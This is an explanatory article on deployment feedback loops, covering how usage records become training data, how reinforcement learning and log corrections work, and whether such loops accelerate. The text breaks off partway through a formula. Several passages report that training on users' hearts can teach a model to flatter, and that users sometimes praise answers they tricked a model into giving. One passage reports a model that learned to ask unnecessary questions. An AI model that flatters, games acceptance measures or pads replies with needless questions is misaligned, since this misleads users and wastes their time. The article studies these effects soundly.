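# Deployment feedback loops: how real-world and industrial use may improve AI models

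## What is a deployment feedback loop, and what is claimed for it?

A deployment feedback loop is a cycle in which people's use of an AI system gives its developer data, tasks or money, the developer uses these to build a better version, and people then use that version more. Many writers call it a data flywheel, after the heavy wheel that stores energy and keeps a machine turning between pushes.

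For example, a programmer types the first half of a line in a code editor, and the editor suggests the rest. The suggestion calls a function that the project dropped last year, so the programmer ignores it. The editor logs the surrounding code, the suggestion and the rejection. The model's developer later trains a new version on many such records, and in a similar spot the new version suggests the right function or nothing. If programmers then find the editor less annoying, more of them leave the feature on, and the log grows faster. The wait between the rejection and the better suggestion may be months, though Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, put it at two hours or less for one training step at Cursor, which makes such an editor.

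Any link in this chain may be weak. The programmer may have rejected a good suggestion because the phone rang. The new version may be better mainly because the developer trained it on more computers. And programmers may not notice the difference, so the log may grow no faster than before.

### How developers make a model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given some text, it returns a probability for every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, a program runs through an enormous body of text from web pages, books and public code. At each position, it compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. After trillions of these comparisons, the model has learned a great deal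 about language and the world, but it is still awkward to use. It may well respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining, and it makes the model follow instructions and do tasks. Developers can train the model on examples of good answers, or ask people which of two answers they prefer and adjust the weights towards the preferred kind. They also use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model acts, receives a score called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. RL is useful because it only requires a way to score attempts, so nobody has to write out the right answer.

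The programmer's rejection can supply such a score. Jain gives a simplified version of the rule: an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has a probability *p* of acceptance, then showing it earns on average

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

The average reward is positive only when *p*, the chance of acceptance, is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance is worth 0.15 on average and one with a 10% chance is worth −0.15, so training pushes the model to make the first suggestion and withhold the second. The developer chooses the reward values but doesn't label individual suggestions as good or bad, because that feedback comes from whether users accept them.

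Developers can also add text that users type to the pre-training data, and use drafts that users have corrected as examples of good answers. But use alone does not change a model's weights. A complaint to a chatbot has no effect on them until the developer trains on it. Some products keep notes about a user and insert them into later conversations, which can look like learning but leaves the weights unchanged. The loop therefore depends on what the developer chooses to record, keep and reward.

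### Usage data and industrial data

Usage data are the records created when people or firms use an AI system: the prompts they type, the suggestions they accept or reject, the edits they make to a draft, the calls the system makes to other software, and how the job turned out. Industrial data come from the work of firms, whether or not those firms use AI.

In an insurer's claims office, the case files and final payouts are industrial data. When a claims handler asks an AI assistant to draft a letter and then rewrites its second paragraph, the request, the draft and the rewrite are usage data. In a codebase, the history of changes and the bug reports are industrial data, and the log of rejected suggestions is usage data. In a factory, industrial data include temperature readings, machine logs and the recorded movements of a robot arm. The OECD's *Big Data* (2016), a background note for competition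 authorities, mentions data on machine components, which firms can use to detect wear and tear. If an inspector overrules a camera system that has marked a sound part as defective, that correction is usage data.

When an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by operating software, does the work itself, its record of the files it opened and the changes it made belongs to both kinds. The distinction is still useful because different parties tend to hold the two kinds of records. Prompts usually pass through the servers of whoever runs the AI system, while sensor readings may never leave the plant.

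### Three ways in which use can help the next model

The obvious channel is data: the developer trains on records of what people did.

Use also shows developers which tasks are worth training on. For example, a developer might find that thousands of accountants ask its assistant to match invoices against bank statements, and that it often gets the totals wrong. Engineers can then build a training environment that simulates this work with invented invoices and statements, where the model practises by RL and its totals are checked automatically. The developer has learned from use that the task matters and that the model is bad at it, but doesn't need to train on any accountant's records.

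The remaining channel is revenue. Customers pay, the developer buys or rents more computing power, and a larger training run produces a better model. This would work even if the developer deleted every conversation at midnight. (Task discovery would partly survive the deletion too, since customers complain to salespeople.)

Writers on flywheels often consider only the data channel, which makes the evidence easy to misread. When a company's user numbers and model quality rise together, the improvement may come from its usage records, a better choice of tasks, or having more money to spend. A company that promises never to train on its customers' files closes only part of the data channel, and the rest of the loop can still operate.

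Each channel also has a substitute. Developers can pay people to write and rate answers, hire accountants to explain their work, and raise money from investors long before they have customers. Jain described most other providers of language models in 2025 as training on fixed data sets or on the work of paid labellers. So besides asking whether use contributed to a model, one has to ask what the developer would have done without it, and how much worse or more expensive that would have been.

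### Three claims that are easy to run together

People who praise deployment feedback loops may be making any of three claims. The improvement claim is that use improves a model, the lead claim is that use gives the model's owner a lead over rivals, and the acceleration claim is that use makes progress accelerate. These claims need different evidence, and someone can believe one and doubt the others.

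The improvement claim is the most modest. Supporting it would require training two versions of a model that differ only in whether the training included data from use, then comparing them, ideally in an A/B test, where the company randomly gives each user one of the versions. A before-and-after comparison is much weaker, since developers change many things between versions. The measure matters too. If the developer trains a model to win acceptances and then counts acceptances, the count will probably go up even if nobody's work has got easier. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes this problem in its coding assistant, Copilot. GitHub had optimised the original version for the highest acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It added other measures, including how many of the accepted characters programmers keep in their code. Good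 evidence for the improvement claim would use a measure like this, which is further from the reward and closer to what users wanted.

Measuring one company's product cannot establish the claim that use gives the company a lead over its rivals. If five companies each had enough users to learn nearly all that users can teach, use would improve all five coding assistants without giving any company a lead. Evidence for the claim would be a competitor with similar staff and money but fewer users, whose product stays behind because the company cannot get equivalent data another way. Evidence that customers choose the leader for its quality would also help, since they may stay out of habit or because of a long contract.

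In *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, Hagiu (2024) distinguishes across-user learning from within-user learning. In across-user learning, the pooled data of all users improve the product for everyone, which helps the owner attract new customers. In within-user learning, a person's or firm's own data improve the product for that person or firm, which makes leaving harder. For example, if an assistant learns one company's house style, that company has a reason to stay, but other companies have no new reason to sign up. Hagiu doubts that data usually protect a leader well, because a newcomer can buy data more easily than it can acquire users, and it can also turn to public data sets, better algorithms or open-source models. He makes an exception for unique customer data, which he thinks are rare. He and Julian Wright have formally modelled when a lead lasts.

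The strongest claim is that improvement accelerates, but a loop can improve a model on every turn without accelerating. If the first turn raises the share of suggestions that programmers accept by 4 percentage points, the second by 2, the third by 1, and each later turn by half the gain before it, the total gain never passes 8 points. Acceleration requires gains per turn that grow, or steady gains from turns that get shorter. A short cycle alone is not evidence of acceleration, because a loop can run every two hours for years without speeding up. A percentage also cannot exceed 100, so gains on such a measure must eventually flatten, even if the model is still getting better at harder work.

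It is also hard to decide what to hold constant. Testing whether data from use speed up improvement means comparing turns of the loop with equal computing power and staff. But if the loop also works through revenue, the extra computing power is part of it. In that case, the evidence needs to show that customers paid for the computing power, since investors might have supplied the money anyway.

### Where the idea came from

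In machine learning, the idea that a system should learn from its own users goes back at least to Mitchell (1985), in *LEAP*. At the time, engineers had to enter an expert system's knowledge by hand, which took too long. The paper proposed "learning apprentice" systems, which would advise a user on a task and learn from the steps the user contributed during normal work. LEAP itself, still under development when the paper appeared, was an apprentice for designing computer chips. A code editor that learns from the programmers who use it today works in much the same way. The paper's definition covers only the half of the loop in which use improves the system, and not whether a better system would attract more users.

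Search engines had far more users than a chip-design assistant could have. Boyan, Freitag and Joachims (1996), in *A Machine Learning Architecture for Optimizing Web Search Engines*, built a system that learned how to combine several rules for ranking web pages from feedback it collected without interrupting users, and they reported much better rankings. Two years later, Brin and Page presented their prototype of Google in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*. Its best-known component, PageRank, scored pages by the links between them and needed no usage data. But Brin and Page wanted people to use the system, partly because they expected some of the most interesting research to draw on such data, which were very hard to get, mainly because companies considered them commercially valuable. This observation is an early form of the lead claim. Joachims (2002) then set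 out a method for training a search engine's rankings on its log of queries and clicks. Earlier methods were difficult and expensive to apply because they needed experts to judge which pages were relevant, whereas ordinary searching produces clicks as a by-product.

By 2005 the idea had spread well beyond search. In *What Is Web 2.0*, O'Reilly described software as a continually updated service that "gets better the more people use it". The phrase covers two kinds of improvement. A telephone network gets better with more users because there are more people to call, which economists call a network effect, while a search engine can get better by learning from its users.

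The second case acquired its own name, the "data network effect", and investors did much to spread it. Turck's essay *The Power of Data Network Effects* described the whole cycle, in which more users contribute more data, the data make the product smarter, and the smarter product brings users back to contribute more. The essay had appeared by 5 January 2016, when Miessler discussed it in *Network Effects vs. Data Network Effects*. Turck's examples were Google's search engine and the recommender systems at Amazon, Netflix and LinkedIn, which suggest what to buy, what to watch or whom to contact. He added that a "flywheel effect" becomes more likely as a company automates more of the loop, a condition that later versions of the idea often drop. If human analysts study the data and somebody else builds their findings into the product, the company is learning as well-run companies always have.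 He also warned of a cold start, in which a new company has no data to build the product that would attract the data.

Turck was a venture capitalist explaining what he invested in, and several of his examples came from his own portfolio. He argued for the lead claim without measuring it. Two months later, another investment firm published a more cautious discussion, *Data Network Effects* (Rampell, Pande and Chokshi, 2016), which pointed out that a huge body of data is not in itself a network effect.

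The same idea worried competition authorities. In October 2016 the OECD note warned that feedback loops between users and data might give some companies market power and tip whole markets towards them. It quoted the Rubicon Project, an automated advertising marketplace, as saying that more transactions gave it more data, which improved its matching of buyers and sellers, which in turn drew in more of both. Because this is the company's own account, it mostly shows that firms were by then describing themselves this way.

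It is unclear who first combined "data" and "flywheel". Turck used "flywheel" for network effects of every kind. *Contracting, Pricing, and Data Collection Under the AI Flywheel Effect*, a paper in the journal *Management Science*, defines the term as the whole cycle, in which customers adopt a product, their data improve it, and the improvement brings further adoption. The paper is about how hard the cycle is to manage when a firm hires an outside provider to build the algorithm, since the additional data may change the provider's incentive to keep improving it. *Data Flywheel*, by the chipmaker NVIDIA, defines the term more loosely as a self-improving loop in which data from AI interactions or processes refine the models, which then give better outcomes and more valuable data. This definition leaves out new customers and rivals, so a firm could run this kind of flywheel on a single internal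 tool, with a fixed number of employees, and gain no lead over anyone.

Chat assistants returned to something like Mitchell's apprentice, but with many more users, whose behavior is harder to interpret. Hagiu counts Google's search engine and Spotify among the rare products with naturally strong loops, because use clearly reveals what people value and the learning is automatic. Credit scoring is one of his weak cases. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. Someone who reads a chatbot's answer and closes the window may be satisfied or may have given up. By January 2024, as Hagiu noted, the makers of chat assistants had begun asking users for feedback through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, choices between alternative answers, and ways to edit a reply.

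## How does a record of use become a better model?

To turn a click on a thumbs-down button into a better model, a developer logs the interaction, removes private data, extracts a signal of how well the model did, and filters out misleading records. The developer then trains the model on the remaining records, tests whether the training made it worse at anything, and releases the new version.

### Logging and private data

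NVIDIA runs an assistant called NVInfo for its own staff. Shukla, Knowles and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Data Flywheel*, list what the system stores for each reply: the question, any rewording of it, the documents the search found, the part of the system that handled the request, the answer, and the time each step took. These details matter because a wrong answer may come from any step, and the question and answer alone cannot show which one.

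Other developers see much less. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that training servers usually have no access to the user's side. An agent's developer may see the command the agent sent and the error message that came back, but not the spreadsheet the agent damaged.

Next, the developer removes secrets and personal details. A program can find passwords and e-mail addresses by their shape, but names and trade secrets are harder because they look like ordinary words. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, describe a pipeline for CodeBuddy, a coding assistant used at Tencent Cloud, in which a language model discards samples that contain passwords, personal details or malicious code. Cleaning also destroys information. If an assistant addressed a letter to the wrong customer, a log with every name blanked out no longer contains the mistake. At NVIDIA,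 company policy restricted the storage of complete question-and-answer pairs, which limited what the engineers could analyse. (Whether a developer has permission to train on the records at all is a separate question.)

### What users' behaviour can reveal

Users give explicit signals on purpose, for example by rating an answer or choosing between two. Developers infer implicit signals from what users do anyway, such as keeping an edit, repeating a question or abandoning a task.

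Ratings are easy to read but rare. Users of Meta's chatbot can attach a heart to a reply, and Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report that about 0.1% of replies receive one. The hearts cluster in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and users often leave them as a friendly goodbye. A heart therefore shows that a user was pleased, but not why or whether the answer was true. Training on such signals can teach a model to flatter. The team chose hearts partly because they correlated with continued use. When the share of chatbot replies that a new user hearted on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. This correlation may arise because people who enjoy chatbots give more hearts and are also more likely to come back.

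A low rating may reflect a hard question rather than a bad answer. Asking users to choose between two answers to the same question avoids this problem. But their choice doesn't show whether either answer was good, and they have to stop and read both, so developers can't ask for it often.

Implicit signals are far more common. If a programmer keeps a suggested function for a week, it was at least good enough to keep, although it may contain a bug that nobody has noticed. Someone who repeats a question probably didn't get what they needed the first time, but they may have worded it badly. An abandoned task is the hardest to interpret, because people leave both when they finish and when they give up. The model's developer needs another clue, such as the same person returning an hour later with the same problem.

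The developer also has to write a rule that turns behaviour into a label, and some of the labels will be wrong. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a modified code editor plugin that reports a suggestion as accepted if the programmer presses Tab, and as rejected if ten seconds pass without a Tab or the programmer edits something else. This rule records a rejection even if a phone call distracted the programmer before they could read the suggestion.

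In chat, much of the feedback on a response is in the user's next message. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, use four categories of negative feedback: the user rephrases the request, points out an error, points out an error and explains how to fix it, or asks for something that was missing. An error explained with its fix is the most useful to a developer because the message contains part of the right answer.

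How common such feedback is depends heavily on how it is defined. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT models. It found no explicit feedback in about 82% of them, negative feedback in 17% and positive feedback in 1%. Liu and colleagues labelled 34 conversations from the same collection by hand and counted 30 of the second messages as feedback. Their sample is small, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance. The results probably differ because many messages asking for more detail count as complaints in one study and as neutral in the other.

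### Filtering

Much genuine feedback should not change the model for everyone. For example, a user who gets a pasta recipe might then say it should be vegan. This is useful for that user, but it doesn't show that every pasta recipe should be vegan. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) sorted real feedback using a model, which classified only 47.9% as applying to all users who might ask the same question. The rest could still be used to adapt the model to the user who gave it.

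Other feedback can teach a model the wrong behavior. Users complain when a chatbot correctly refuses a dangerous request, and Liu and colleagues found users praising answers that they had tricked a model into giving. A few such records can do a lot of harm. Peng and colleagues used WildChat to train a model that scores answers, and their filter corrected the labels of 572 justified refusals in a data set of about 186,000 items. The smaller of their two models preferred the correct refusal in 90.4% of test cases with the filter and 28.5% without it.

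Developers also have to decide how much of each kind of record to keep. In a code editor, the right response is very often to suggest nothing, and training samples that show this are called empty. Dong and colleagues found that with 50,000 training samples, one empty sample for every ten non-empty ones worked best. With too many empty samples, the model learned to suggest nothing even when a suggestion would have helped.

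### Routes from records to weights

The simplest route is to train on recorded work sessions. The model learns to predict each step that a person or a successful agent took, much as it learned to predict the next token in pre-training. This works well if whoever did the work was good at it. But real sessions are full of detours and failed attempts, and the model learns to predict those too. A developer can keep only the sessions that ended well, but even those may contain several bad steps.

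Fine-tuning on corrected answers leaves out the user's detours and keeps only the final result. When the coding assistant CodeBuddy makes a suggestion, the pipeline of Dong and colleagues marks the code just before and just after the cursor. It waits until the programmer moves to another file or changes the marked code, then takes the code now between the marks as the right answer. A larger model trims this to the length of one suggestion, and the assistant's model is trained to produce it from the original context. Over five months, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The team was improving every part of the pipeline during those months, so this before-and-after comparison doesn't isolate what the corrections contributed. Dong and colleagues also warn that the final code may be a quick workaround, which the model would then learn.

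Chat users rarely write out the answer they wanted. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a way around this, which is to compare the model's original answer with the one it would have given if it had seen the user's next message, and to train it towards the second. The paper reports better alignment and instruction-following after training on WildChat conversations.

Liu and colleagues tried something similar, but had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write the new answers. It wrote one set after seeing the users' complaints and another from the original questions alone. The researchers then trained smaller models on each set. The set written with the complaints led to higher scores in three of four comparisons on a test of short questions, but lower scores in all four on a test of longer, harder ones. So for hard questions, a developer with access to a stronger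 model might have done better to ignore the users' complaints.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues dispute the pessimistic reading. They had a large and a small model revise 1,000 flawed answers from real conversations. The large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the user's feedback and 70% without it, and the small model in 53% with feedback and 26% without. Where only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, they asked another model which revision was better. For the large model's revisions, it picked the fixed answer only 34% of the time. If automatic judges often miss real corrections, tests that rely on them will undervalue feedback. This objection is reasonable, but the study measured revisions, not training, and on the real conversations its automatic check for whether a problem was fixed agreed only weakly with human labels. The study shows that users often know something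 the model doesn't. It is still unclear whether training on that knowledge works better than training on a stronger model's answers.

A developer can often use the same record in more than one way. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) treats a user's edit of a draft as supervision, as a preference or as a reward. As supervision, the edited draft is an example for the model to copy. As a preference, the edited draft is paired with the original, which the user evidently liked less. As a reward, the edit is turned into a number, for example by giving a lower reward for a longer edit.

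Preferences usually go into a reward model, a separate model that learns to score answers. The standard method assumes that if two answers have scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, users will prefer the first with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)).

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability that the first is preferred is 50%, and if the first scores higher by 1, it is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The reward model can then score millions of answers that no user has seen. This applies scarce feedback to many more answers, along with any bias it contains. Peng and colleagues trained on four grades of satisfaction inferred from users' follow-up messages instead of pairs. They also found that, for data sets of equal size, the one with ten times as many distinct users gave a better reward model.

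Direct RL on live interactions derives rewards from what users do instead of from a reward model, as Cursor does with its code suggestions and, more recently, its coding agent. It needs a rule that converts behaviour into a number, which is easier to write for a press of the Tab key than for a long message of mixed complaints. The developer must also be able to update a live product continually, which most academic groups can't do. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), for example, applies RL to a fixed set of real conversations and leaves training on live interactions for later work.

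Finally, developers can turn failures into tests and training environments, such as one with invented invoices and automatic checks of the totals. The model can then practise the task thousands of times without involving another user. These environments are weakest at simulating the user. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues observe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that, in coding, the computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it.

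### The reinforcement learning update

In RL, the model changes in proportion to

E[(*r* − *b*) ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)].

Here *s* is the situation, such as the code around the cursor, *a* is the action the model took, and π(*a* | *s*) is the probability it gave to that action. The reward is *r*, and *b* is a baseline, often the average reward. ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which to move the weights so that the logarithm of this probability rises fastest. E is the expected value, an average over many situations and actions. The formula multiplies how much better or worse than usual each action turned out by the direction that makes the action more likely, then averages the results. Moving the weights in the resulting direction makes actions that did better than usual more likely and the others less likely.

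Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that the baseline reduces noise without changing the average update. For example, suppose a model chooses between two wordings with equal probability, and users always rate the first 5 and the second 4. A single adjustable number controls the choice, and raising it favours the first wording. The gradient is +0.5 when the model uses the first wording and −0.5 when it uses the second. Without a baseline, the update is 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 or 4 × (−0.5) = −2, so individual updates swing widely around their average of +0.25. Subtracting a baseline of 4.5 from each rating makes the update 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the first wording and (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25 for the second, so every update equals the average.

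The formula averages over actions that the current model takes, but after one update, the log holds the previous version's actions. Developers call data from the version being trained "on-policy" data. As Jain explains, Cursor can get more of it only by putting the new version in front of users and seeing how it behaves. Old logs still have some value, but using them requires a correction.

### What a log leaves out

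A log records what happened after the action the system took, but not what would have happened if it had taken a different one. If the system chose its actions for a reason, the worse action can look better in the log.

Suppose a support assistant handles 500 easy questions and 500 hard ones. It sends a link to a help page for 90% of the easy questions and 10% of the hard ones, and writes out the steps for the rest.

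| | Links sent | Problem solved | Steps written | Problem solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 450 | 360 (80%) | 50 | 45 (90%) |
| Hard questions | 50 | 15 (30%) | 450 | 225 (50%) |
| All questions | 500 | 375 (75%) | 500 | 270 (54%) |

Written steps work better than links for both easy and hard questions. Links look much better in the bottom row, at 75% against 54%, only because the assistant mostly sent them to people with easy questions. A developer who trained on the totals would teach the assistant to favor links, which work less well.

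The correction is to divide each success by the probability with which the assistant chose that action. Each easy question answered with steps stands for ten, because the assistant chose steps for only one in ten. The estimate for writing out the steps every time is

(45 / 0.1 + 225 / 0.9) / 1,000 = (450 + 250) / 1,000 = 70%,

and for sending the link every time it is

(360 / 0.9 + 15 / 0.1) / 1,000 = (400 + 150) / 1,000 = 55%.

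These are the right answers for an even mix of easy and hard questions. The developer needs to know only how likely the assistant was to take each action it took, not which questions were hard. Statisticians call this method inverse propensity scoring, and *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015) uses it to train new systems on the logs of old ones.

The method has several limits. Large weights magnify the effect of chance. If three more of the 50 easy questions answered with steps had gone badly, the estimate would have fallen by 3 points. The method also fails if the old system always did the same thing. *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging* (2017) considers a translation system that always shows its top choice. The probability of every recorded action is then 1, so dividing by it changes nothing, and the log contains no information about translations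 that users never saw. A developer who wants to learn from logs later should therefore let the system vary its behaviour a little, which means knowingly giving some users the second-best answer. The weights also correct only for which action the system took, not for which users chose to rate it, because nobody knows how likely a given person is to click a button.

For data from an older version of a model, the weight is the new version's probability for an answer divided by the old version's. These weights can quickly become very large for language models. If the new version gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability just 5% higher than the old one did, the weight for the whole answer is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, and that single answer could outweigh thousands of others. A common RL algorithm, PPO, limits how much each ratio can affect an update, which keeps training stable but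 makes old data less useful. Old logs still have some value for this kind of training, but it falls as the model changes.

### Testing and release

Training that improves one behaviour can worsen another. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model on tasks with a simulated user who initially left out necessary information, so the model had to ask for it. Afterwards, the model also asked unnecessary questions in other conversations. The developers added two automatic graders, one that penalised padding such as needless follow-ups and one that penalised withholding an answer, and the model then asked unnecessary questions less often. They had noticed the problem because they checked behaviour outside the training tasks, which is the purpose of regression tests.

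A reward model can also serve as a test. Han and colleagues used one to score ten past versions of Meta's chatbot on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. The versions' average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with their rates of hearts in A/B tests. Han and colleagues propose blocking any version that scores badly. They also propose separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety, because hearts mostly track a positive tone. A version that passes usually goes to a small group of users first, and the developer keeps the old version ready in case something goes wrong.

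### How many users does it take to see an improvement?

At release, a developer can compare the old and new versions in an A/B test, and here the number of users matters a great deal. Suppose the old version succeeds half the time. To detect a gain of *d*, each arm of the test needs roughly

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / *d*²

interactions. The figure 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of tests in which the versions are really equal (5% significance), and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real gain of this size (80% power). For a gain of 1 percentage point, *d* is 0.01 and *n* is about 39,000. For 0.1 points it is about 3.9 million, since a gain ten times smaller needs a hundred times as much data. The formula treats interactions as independent. If the same few people supply most of them, the developer needs more.

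Differences in rare signals are even harder to detect. Han and colleagues compared versions of Meta's chatbot on a million prompts each. One new version raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, from about 1,000 hearts to about 1,097. Even a million prompts per version only just distinguished the two. The *p*-value was 0.034, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this big about 3% of the time.

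Cursor's editor handles over 400 million requests a day, according to Jain. Even if only one request in ten led to a visible suggestion, the editor could collect enough data within hours to detect a gain of 0.1 points. NVInfo gets about 2,000 questions a week, so detecting a gain of 1 point there would take 39 weeks, even if the engineers could tell whether every answer had worked. If they relied on employees' ratings, of which they received 1,224 in three months, it would take about 16 years.

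Firms with few users can still learn from them. Detecting a gain of 10 points takes only about 390 interactions in each arm, so a small firm can find and fix large faults. It can also run both versions on the same fixed set of questions, which removes the noise from some questions being harder than others. But it can't make hundreds of tiny changes and use data from its users to decide which ones to keep. Products with many users can improve this way long after the obvious faults have been fixed.

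### A small case from start to finish: NVInfo

NVInfo is available to more than 30,000 employees, and about 800 use it each week. A "router", originally a model with 70 billion weights, sends each question to one of seven specialised parts, such as those for company policies and the cafeteria menu. Another step rewords the question before the search. In the three months after release, Shukla and colleagues collected 1,224 ratings, roughly one for every 20 questions. Of these, 729 were positive and 495 were negative.

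Routing errors caused 26 of the negative ratings. For instance, the router sent a question about vacation days in Canada to the part that handles public holidays. The team also read 250 of the complaints by hand and found 10 in which the rewording had gone wrong. In one, the system expanded the acronym RESS to "Resource Planning" instead of "Real Estate & Site Services". Ten in 250 is 4%, although the paper gives a rate of 3.2%. Together, these two faults explain less than a tenth of the complaints, and the rest had other causes, including poor searches and badly written answers.

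To find more routing errors, the team used a language model as a judge. It flagged 140 cases, of which people confirmed 32. The paper reports that the judge detected routing errors at a rate of 77%, but 77% is also the share of its flags that were false alarms. The team added the 32 corrections to 729 other examples, removed duplicates, and used 60% of the remaining 685 for training and 40% for testing. A model with 8 billion weights, fine-tuned on this data, routed 96% of the test questions correctly, the same score as the old model. The new model was cheaper to run, at about a tenth of the size, and faster, taking 0.08 seconds instead of 0.26.

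For the rewording fault, the team chose 4 of the 10 real examples and had a much larger model generate 5,000 artificial ones like them. A smaller model fine-tuned on most of these reached 77.5% accuracy, compared with 73.8% for the old model. The team tested the models on the remaining 500 or so artificial examples, so the test measured how well the new model handled questions like the ones it had trained on. With so few questions, the 3.7-point difference could also be luck, unless the two models mostly failed on the same ones.

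These figures come from test sets, so they don't show whether employees gave fewer negative ratings afterwards. Even the gain in speed would be hard for employees to notice, because the two changes save about one second and NVInfo previously took around 12 seconds to answer. The employees mainly helped by showing the engineers where to look. Four real mistakes led to 5,000 training examples, but a larger model wrote those examples, and an engineer who had spent a week asking NVInfo about acronyms might have found the same fault.

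## Does the loop speed itself up or level off?

NVIDIA's engineers ran NVInfo through the loop once. If a developer repeats the cycle for years, the gains may compound or fade. Which happens depends on how much an AI model improves with more data, and how much more people use it when it improves. A small mathematical model with assumed numbers illustrates how the two combine.

### A minimal model of the loop

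Let quality, *Q*, be the number of tasks a model attempts per mistake, so that a quality of 10 means one mistake in every ten tasks. Let *D* be the developer's stock of useful data from use. Then

*Q* = *A* × *D*^*b*.

Here *A* covers everything else that affects the model's quality, such as computing power and training methods. The exponent *b*, which economists call an elasticity, measures how strongly quality responds to data. If *b* is 0.1, then 1% more data raises quality by about 0.1%.

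Usage, *U*, rises with quality:

*U* = *N* × *Q*^*e*.

If *e* is 2, a model that is 1% better gets about 2% more use. *N* covers other influences on usage, such as price, habit and marketing. Finally, the stock of data changes each year by

*s* × *U* − *d* × *D*,

where *s* is the share of usage that the developer turns into training signal, and *d* is the rate at which old data lose their value.

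Putting the three together, the yearly inflow of data is proportional to *D*^(*b* × *e*). With *b* = 0.1 and *e* = 2, the product *b* × *e* is 0.2. Doubling the stock then raises the inflow by only 15%, because 2^0.2 is 1.15, but it doubles the amount lost to decay. Decay eventually catches up with the inflow, and the stock settles at

*D* = (*s* × *N* × *A*^*e* / *d*)^(1 / (1 − *b* × *e*)).

Suppose the developer doubles *s*, perhaps by learning from follow-up messages as well as ratings. The outer exponent is 1 / 0.8, or 1.25, so the steady stock rises by a factor of 2^1.25, about 2.4. Quality then rises by about 9%, since 2.4^0.1 is about 1.09. Without the extra use that the better model attracts, the stock would have doubled and quality would have risen by 7%. The loop therefore adds only about 2 percentage points, and the rest comes from making better use of the records. The gain takes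 time. If *d* is 0.5 a year, quality is 3.6% higher after one year, 5.6% after two and 8.1% after five.

The loop adds much more if usage responds more strongly to quality. This table keeps *b* at 0.1 and shows the eventual effect of doubling *s*:

| *e* | *b* × *e* | Steady data stock | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 times | +7% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2.4 times | +9% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4 times | +15% |
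| 9 | 0.9 | 1,024 times | +100% |

When *b* × *e* is above 1, the loop can run away. At 1.2, doubling the stock raises inflow by 130% but decay by only 100%, so a large enough stock grows faster and faster. A small stock still shrinks because its inflow starts out below its decay, which is a version of the cold start that Turck warned about. If *b* is 0.1, the loop can run away only if *e* is above 10. Cutting a model's mistakes by 10% would then have to nearly triple its use, and the next 10% cut would have to nearly triple it again.

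Neither *s* nor *d* appears in the condition for running away. Extracting more signal or slowing the decay raises the level at which a weak loop settles, but doesn't stop it from settling. Even if data never lost value, improvement would slow in a loop with *b* × *e* = 0.2. Its stock of data would grow for ever, but quality would eventually rise only as the eighth root of time, so reaching twice the quality would take 256 times as long.

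### Diminishing returns to data

Since quality is the number of tasks per mistake, mistakes in this model fall in proportion to *D*^−0.1. Each doubling of the data removes about 7% of the remaining mistakes, so an AI model that made 100 mistakes in a thousand tasks would make 93 after one doubling. Halving the mistakes takes ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the data. A developer with one year of records would need about a thousand years of them at the same level of use to halve its model's mistakes, even if none of the records went out of date.

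The real curve may be worse, because some mistakes would remain however much data the developer collected. A user may leave out something the model needs to know, or ask about an event that hasn't happened yet. Suppose 40 of the 100 mistakes are like this. Doubling the data removes 7% of the other 60, which leaves about 96 in total. To get down to 50, the developer would have to cut the 60 to 10, which would take 6^10, or about 60 million, times as much data.

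A 7% cut in mistakes may still be worthwhile for a product with millions of users, but a developer on this curve has to multiply its data again for each further 7% cut.

### Why better prediction runs out

Farboodi and Veldkamp (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *A Model of the Data Economy* without assuming a fixed exponent. In their model, firms use data to make forecasts. For example, a grocer decides how much milk to order, and the right amount drifts from week to week. The closer the order is to that amount, the more valuable the grocer's output. Every sale also produces data about next week's demand, so a grocer who sells more has more data to forecast with.

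Farboodi and Veldkamp measure a firm's knowledge by the precision of its forecast, which is 1 divided by the average squared error. They derive how quickly this knowledge goes out of date:

depreciation rate = 1 − 1 / (ρ² + σ² × precision).

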